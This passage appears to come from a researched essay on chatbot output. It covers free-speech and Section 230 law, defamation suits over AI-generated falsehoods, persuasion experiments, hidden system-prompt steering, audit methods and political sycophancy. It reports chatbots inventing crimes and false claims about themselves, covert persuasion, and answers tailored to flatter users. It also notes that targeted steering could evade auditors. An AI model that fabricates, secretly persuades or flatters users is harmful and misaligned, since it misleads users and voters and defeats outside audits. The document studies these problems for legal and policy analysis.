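The judge declined to decide "at this stage" whether chatbots have constitutional protection, and she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, as the Free Speech Center notes. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. The case has reportedly settled along with similar suits in other states (midwesterncitizen, in *When Chatbots Talk*), so no appeals court will review her ruling, which does not bind other judges.

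#### The developer's expression

One way to protect chatbot output is to treat it as the developer's own expression, because people at the company choose the training text, write the principles and decide what the model should refuse. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller writes of the FTC's plan to treat undisclosed steering as deception, "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing." He relies on *Moody*, which protected a platform's choices about its main feed, and on a 2011 decision that gave video games full protection.

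Nobody at the company chose the particular sentence its product produced, and some justices have expressed doubts about whether automated judgments are expressive. In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Barrett wrote that an algorithm simply carries out a human choice when a platform's owners tell it to delete posts that support a certain position. She was less sure that any person makes an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out what that means. Justice Alito, writing for three justices, asked whether an algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a person's when even its programmers can't explain them.

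Barrett's contrast applies within a single chatbot. An instruction to present both sides of the abortion debate is a human decision about what to say, and the model carries it out. The exact wording of the answer reflects human choice less directly, and a criminal record that the model invents reflects it even less. So the developer's claim is strongest when it deliberately shapes the model's political answers, which is what a balance rule would try to control. Judge Hinkle's protection of "mixed curation" in the Florida case supports the same conclusion.

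#### The user's right to receive it

A second theory rests on the rights of the person reading the answer, regardless of who wrote it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign publisher had any. Sunstein argues on similar grounds that government may not suppress a viewpoint in AI output, though he concedes that the courts have not settled whether people have a right to hear from a machine when no human is speaking.

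This theory works well against a ban. If a state prohibited chatbots from criticising the governor, users would lose information they wanted, and Conway's ruling suggests that the company could sue on their behalf. The theory is less reliable against a rule that requires companies to add material. In *Red Lion*, the justices used the rights of viewers and listeners to justify the fairness doctrine, because replies gave the audience more to hear. A state could defend a balance rule for chatbots in the same way. A company would probably need to show that its own expression was also at stake to defeat that argument.

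#### Neither

Garcia's supporters argued that the output was not speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that language models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic also pointed out that copyright law denies protection to work without a human author. That comparison is weak because the First Amendment protects people who publish bare facts, which nobody can copyright.

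Garcia's lawyers also cited a case about a talking cat named Blackie, whose owners had objected to paying for a business licence to exhibit him. The appeals court remarked that a cat "cannot be considered a 'person'" with rights under the Bill of Rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. But Character Technologies was asserting rights for itself and its users, not for its chatbot, and they have a stronger claim to those rights than a cat does.

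The strongest objection to the theory is what it would let government do. EFF warns that without any protection, officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a law that lets chatbots recognise only two genders (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). People who want companies to answer for a teenager's death may not want to give officials that power, but a ruling that output isn't speech would be hard to confine to cases like Garcia's. It would be safer for judges to treat output as speech, since they can still decide that a particular claim, such as one about defective design, survives.

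No later decision has settled the question. A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing whether the First Amendment protects the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Why Section 230 may not help

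Platforms have depended even more on Section 230 than on the First Amendment. The law bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a company's model writes a sentence, the company seems at least partly responsible for creating it.

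Whether Section 230 protects the company may depend on how much the model added. Suppose a web page falsely states that a mayor took bribes. Section 230 protects a search engine that links to the page or shows an extract, because it is passing on someone else's information. If an AI summary faithfully repeats the accusation and names the page, the company can still argue that the harmful part came from the page's author. But if the page says the mayor investigated bribery and the summary says she took bribes, the model added the false accusation. Courts already ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and in this case it plainly did.

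Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said it should not cover tools like ChatGPT. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain in a Hoover Institution discussion why it offers no protection for AI-generated falsehoods. Google's lawyers may not expect much from it either. When the company asked a Delaware court in November 2025 to dismiss a defamation suit, it raised three arguments, and Section 230 was not among them.

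Even where Section 230 applies, it may no longer end cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in litigation against social media companies, that the law is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230* includes sharp criticism of the ruling, on the ground that quick dismissal was the law's main benefit.

### The defamation cases

Defamation law gives people a remedy for false statements of fact that damage their reputations, but not for slant alone. Andrew Bailey could not have won a defamation case for Trump by showing that chatbots ranked Trump last on antisemitism, because the ranking is an opinion. Public figures also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Supreme Court derived that requirement from the First Amendment in *New York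 Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

#### Mark Walters and OpenAI

OpenAI won the first of these suits to reach judgment. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document, and the summary it produced described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before and had seen repeated warnings about errors. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false.

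The ruling depended heavily on one unusually sceptical reader. It does little for a company whose users believe what they read.

#### Robby Starbuck, Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), also objected to a false claim that he had been arrested. Feiner reported in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. The two sides did not disclose whether Meta paid him.

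These terms went well beyond repairing the injury. Meta could have corrected the false claim without taking any view on politics, but it gave an activist some influence over how its model treats political subjects. Outsiders can't tell which answers, if any, Meta changed on his advice. The arrangement resembles the ombudsman that Skydance promised while its merger was pending, except that Starbuck was a private citizen whose only power over Meta was his lawsuit.

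He sued Google that October for $15 million. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had shot a man in the leg and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google did not argue that any of them were true. It answered that the problems mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, that it had "addressed in 2023" (PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*).

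In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can be. To survive the motion, Starbuck had to show only that he could conceivably win, a lower standard than federal courts apply.

Some of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot. It had told him that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these claims but disbelieve everything the chatbot said about him. Adams replied that, "sensational as that theory may be", she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour at such an early stage.

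Those admissions will probably matter little once there is real evidence. A chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations, so the number of users was probably fictional, like the ex-wife. Starbuck's better evidence is that Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared.

The claim about engineered bias still matters because it lets a plaintiff bring a complaint about slant into a defamation case. If Google's staff had tuned the model against conservatives, that would help show malice, and Starbuck can now demand internal documents to look for proof. A plaintiff who gets past a motion to dismiss can ask the court to compel disclosure, which Senator Hawley could not do when he asked Facebook in 2019 to open its procedures to an outsider.

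Starbuck was also the activist whose treatment Senator Blackburn raised with Google before she complained about Gemma. Blackburn, too, described the model's false allegation about her as defamation, but she wrote to Google instead of suing and got a result within days. Starbuck's lawsuit took nine months just to get past Google's first motion.

#### Private businesses and ordinary searches

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. AI Overviews had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, but he had sued other firms in the industry. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts because of the false statement. This kind of case may be more dangerous for Google than Starbuck's case, because a private business usually has to prove only carelessness, and a cancelled contract is good evidence that someone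 believed the statement and acted on it.

James Keene's case shows how much the setting matters. Keene, a former drug dealer, went undercover in prison for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. In 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" got AI Overviews stating that Keene was serving a life sentence, and one version stated that it was for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim.

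Google relied on the Walters ruling, but in September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let most of the case proceed. He reasoned that someone who types a name into Google is "seeking factual information, not AI work product", and that a citation makes a false statement more convincing because few readers will check the source (Reason). If other courts agree, AI Overviews will carry more legal risk than a separate chatbot whose users know it makes mistakes.

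Keene amended his complaint in October. He alleges that in June 2026, more than a year after he first told Google about the error, an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists several newer statements that he disputes, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin". Those are much closer to the truth and will be harder to win on.

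Some claims go to private arbitration instead of being decided by a judge. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle, and the court sent the dispute to arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

### Claiming the words and answering for them

These cases seem to leave AI companies with a trade-off. A company that calls its chatbot's answers its own expression has a better defence against a balance rule. But it also has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230, which covers only information provided by someone else, and is more exposed to lawsuits over those answers.

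Newspapers such as *The Miami Herald* have long claimed every editorial as their own, been free to refuse to print a reply, and had to answer for libel. They can bear that risk partly because of the actual malice rule, which is a free-speech protection. The same holds for chatbots. Adams applied the rule to Google's output without anyone disputing it. If a court held that the output was not speech, Google would have trouble claiming the rule's protection, so denying authorship could make libel suits more dangerous. Calling the answers speech would not create a new liability because, as Sunstein points out, libel is unprotected whether a person or a machine produces it.

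The main drawback of claiming authorship is therefore losing the protection of Section 230, which companies probably can't count on for sentences their models compose anyway. That protection matters even less in a dispute over political balance, because an answer about tariffs doesn't defame anybody, whether it is even-handed or one-sided. Companies facing a balance rule should be expected to say that the answers are theirs.

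A newspaper editor usually reads a story before printing it, so a plaintiff can ask what the editor believed, but nobody reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A public figure must show that particular people responsible for the statement acted with malice, which is close to impossible when a chatbot produces a falsehood once, without warning. The company's position gets much worse after a complaint. A newspaper can print a correction and not repeat the mistake, but a model may produce the same falsehood again in different words, and the plaintiff can then say that the company knew it was false.

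Companies also rely on disclaimers as a defence. Google told the court in Keene's case that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not think AI Overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's' *Google* (2026)). Durkin answered by quoting Google's own description of search as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". This conflict is more awkward than the one over authorship, because a company that tells a judge users do not take its answers as fact, while advertising them as accurate, helps the FTC argue that its advertising deceives people.

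The easiest way for a company to avoid being sued over its chatbot's answers is to have the chatbot say less. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated the false claim that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped expose it. By late 2024 users had noticed that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer instead of writing his name. A newspaper could hardly cover local politics if it refused to name the mayor, but a chatbot company loses very little by blocking one name. Compared with most people, politicians have more reason to threaten such suits, and voters have more reason to ask a chatbot about them.

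## Private, adjustable conversation and the limits of balance rules

Everyone who tuned in to WGCB in November 1964 heard the same attack on Fred Cook, and the FCC could judge the station by a tape or transcript. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person. This second large difference from the earlier cases would create problems for a balance rule even if the courts allowed one.

Two people who type the same question may also get different answers. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so repeating a question can change the wording and sometimes the emphasis of the answer. The answer also depends on how the user phrased the question, earlier messages in the conversation, what the chatbot has stored from previous conversations, and the user's standing instructions. Google and Facebook also tailored what people saw, but they mostly arranged items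 that others could find for themselves. Nobody except the user may ever see a particular chatbot answer.

### A reply rule applied to one conversation

Suppose Congress revived the fairness doctrine for chatbots, including a right of reply. Dana rents a flat in a city that will soon vote on rent control. She asks a chatbot what the measure would do and gets a neutral summary. She then says her rent has gone up twice in two years and asks whether the measure would help her. The chatbot says it probably would and adds one sentence about the risk that developers will build less. Finally, she asks for a message urging her sister to vote for the measure, and the chatbot writes one.

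It isn't clear what counts as the broadcast. The message to the sister is completely one-sided, but Dana asked for that. The answer about her rent leans towards the measure, but a landlord who asked about his own interests would probably have got the opposite answer. The FCC judged a station by its overall programming, and the nearest equivalent is everything the chatbot told anyone in the city about rent control. If more tenants than landlords ask, that total will favour the measure even if the chatbot treats both groups alike. Balancing the total also wouldn't help Dana, because she never sees what the chatbot tells landlords, whereas a regular listener to a balanced station would eventually hear the other side.

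Nobody is in a good position to complain. Dana got what she wanted. The local landlords' association has a motive, but it doesn't know about the conversation. If it asked the chatbot the same questions, it would get its own answers, not Dana's. Unless she posted a screenshot, it could not give the date, the time and a summary of the views aired, as the FCC required. Even if she did post one, she might have cropped out the request that produced the answer.

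The company may have a record of the conversation, unless Dana has deleted it. But an official who read it would learn how she was deciding to vote. A government that collected such records to check for balance would threaten political freedom more than a slanted answer about rent would.

A right of reply also fails as a remedy. The free spots the radio station KKHI gave its critics reached roughly the same audience as the paid ones. The chatbot company could send Dana the landlords' case a week later, but that would reveal it was tracking her politics. It could tilt its answers to the next tenant the other way, but that would mislead someone who had nothing to do with the dispute. The only workable remedy is to put opposing arguments into every answer about rent control, which is a rule about how chatbots must write rather than a right of reply.

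### How far a conversation moves opinions

These gaps matter more because private conversations with AI have changed people's political views in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which they had told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 version) moved opinions by 11.8 points and xAI's Grok 3 moved them by 9.1. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

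Opinions about candidates are harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), tested chatbots that argued for one of the two main candidates in each of three national elections. Waldron (2026) summarises the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In a study of more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, opposing voters shifted about 10 points. Americans probably moved less because they had settled their views of Trump long before.

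The effect on how Americans said they would vote was smaller. Conversations favouring Harris raised her support by about 2 points, and those favouring Trump raised his by about 1.4. The researchers had told these participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its real purpose only afterwards. The results therefore show the effect of a hidden advocate on people who have agreed to discuss politics with an AI.

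The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and found that supplying information worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. They also found that tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to a baseline of 8.5, so the common fear of personalised manipulation looks exaggerated. When Lin and colleagues stopped their Canadian chatbots from using facts, the gain in stated votes for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

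Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. In their two American studies, a back-and-forth exchange was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Their British experiments are probably the better guide because they were so large.

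In a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, competed against AI to change people's views on British policy. The debaters chose the issues and the researchers paid them to prepare, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. A right of reply would therefore not put a human opponent on equal terms, at least in text.

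#### Accuracy

Most of what the persuasive chatbots told people was true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, mostly with an AI model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 percent as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

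In all three countries in the election experiments, chatbots given mirrored instructions made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-leaning candidate than for the left-leaning one. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed this, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting fact-checkers. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that the models have more information that helps one side than the other. Whatever the reason, a rule that made chatbots argue equally hard for both sides might give one side's supporters more false information.

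### What happens outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers recruited people, chose the subject and instructed the chatbot to persuade them. Very few real conversations are like that. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment also hear competing messages and can ignore the chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a full-featured chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and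 some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

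One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it, though they used it just as much during the study.

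This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could secretly swing an election by changing a system prompt. But it covers one policy that few people feel strongly about, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild and did not train the models to persuade. It also doesn't measure the effect of a general lean to the left or right across hundreds of subjects over several years. Velez and colleagues reply that auditors could spot such a lean more easily, which is true but leaves open how many minds it would change.

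Data on real use also suggests that political conversations are rare. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20 percent. Anthropic's figures for late September, which Velez and colleagues cite, put elections and voting at 0.51 percent of conversations and requests for a voting recommendation at 0.01 percent. Politics, policy and social issues, broadly defined, made up 5.75 percent. Users of other chatbots may behave differently.

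Even a small share of a very large total can be a lot of voters. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people using AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. Someone who asks about a county council race may have no other source and no firm opinion, much like the Americans who read about an Australian election in the search-ranking experiments. If chatbots do sway votes, they are most likely to do so in races like this.

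### Matched tests and published instructions

A chatbot is easier to test than a television station because it will answer the same question as often as anyone asks. A researcher can swap the parties in a question and ask it again in seconds, but nobody could make a station repeat last night's news with the parties reversed. Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, repetition is also needed to measure how often they are slanted. If a chatbot gives a one-sided answer to a certain question 5 percent of the time, 1,000 repetitions would measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, while one screenshot would reveal almost nothing about it. Companies already test this way, both for slant and for other behavior. Anthropic, for example, wrote more than 200 questions about the 2026 midterms, each with three variations, to check whether Claude searched the web when users asked about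 elections.

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect it by repeating prompts and watching for a change. This should work when a company changes the answers for everyone, but less well if it steers only certain users, such as undecided voters whose past conversations revealed their doubts. Auditors can open accounts and give them invented histories, but they would have to guess which history triggers the steering.

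Companies can also publish their instructions. Some already release the system prompt, and some publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how the company wants its model to respond. Unlike a balance rule, a requirement to publish both would not make officials define a neutral answer or read anyone's conversations, and it would stand a better chance in court. Critics could also test a model against its specification. If a company has written that its model should help supporters of both parties equally well, critics can use mirrored requests to check whether it does.

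Disclosure works best against the kind of steering that Velez and colleagues imitated, because anyone who read their chatbot's system prompt would have seen the secret instructions. Publishing a prompt protects users only if the company is actually running that prompt, so someone outside the company needs to be able to check. The model also reads personal information, such as its notes on the user, which a company can't publish but can show to that user.

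Disclosure is much weaker against slant that comes from training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Publishing the system prompt would have revealed neither change. Vargiu and Nai want companies to disclose the objectives of post-training as well, which would help. But even an honest statement of objectives would not reveal unintended behavior, such as Google's Gemini drawing Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Published instructions are therefore a reasonable substitute for a balance rule only if outsiders also test what the model does.

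### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic chatbot leans toward whatever each user already believes, while most complaints about slant assume a fixed lean to the left or right. If a chatbot tells 100 supporters of tariffs and 100 opponents that the evidence is on their side, its average lean is zero, and a regulator who checked its total output would find it balanced. Yet all 200 people would have received a one-sided answer, and at least half would have been misled about the evidence.

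Models move towards the Republican answer when a user claims to be a conservative, and Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that chatbots validate the political views people already hold. This flattery can be hard to separate from legitimate help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic advice on the Los Angeles mayoral primary because she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. A balance rule that made Claude add the case for Pratt would have been absurd, because she had already chosen her goal. But Claude would have been sycophantic if it had also changed its account of the candidates' records to please her. A tester can check for this by asking the same factual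 question as a Democrat and as a Republican and seeing whether the facts stay the same, even if the advice reasonably differs.

State officials have already objected to sycophancy, though not on political grounds. On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, about deaths, delusions and harm to children that they linked to chatbots. They defined sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval and blamed it partly on post-training. They asked the companies to test models before release, accept independent audits, publish the results and report areas where models could show bias or sycophancy. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law.

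Officials from both parties could sign because flattery doesn't help either side and none of their requests requires defining political balance. The same tests and audits would work quite well for political sycophancy. Enforcement would be harder, because a prosecutor can point to a user who was harmed after a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but a voter who is told she was right has no obvious injury and no reason to complain.

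### Choosing a chatbot's politics

Users can also choose a slant openly. Many chatbots let them write standing instructions or pick a persona, so someone can ask for every answer to come from a conservative economist or a socialist historian. Openly partisan chatbots, such as Gab's Arya, are supposed to have the politics built in. In principle these choices remove the deception, and the federal purchasing order makes an exception for partisan judgements that a user requests. A wide choice also weakens the case for regulating any one company's answers. But a chatbot's answers may not match its advertised politics. In The Washington Post's test, most of Arya's answers leaned left.

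Partisan chatbots will probably remain a niche product. Talk radio after the fairness doctrine and the news links people choose on Google give some reason to expect people to sort themselves by party when they have a choice. But listeners pick a talk station for the talk, while most people pick a chatbot for work, homework and errands, and few will give up the best assistant for their job because of its answer on tariffs. Companies that want customers from both parties also have a reason to avoid an obvious slant, which seems to put off Republicans and made people in the basic-income experiment less inclined to keep using their chatbot. Figures on which chatbots each party's voters use would test this prediction better than this reasoning does.

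Sorting is more likely to happen inside a single product. A chatbot that remembers its users' politics and tends to agree with them could give Democrats and Republicans different accounts of the same bill without either group switching companies. The public dispute over bias might fade because both groups would like what they read. A regulator that waited for complaints, as the FCC did, would receive none. Auditors could still find the difference by asking the same questions from a Democrat's account and a Republican's.
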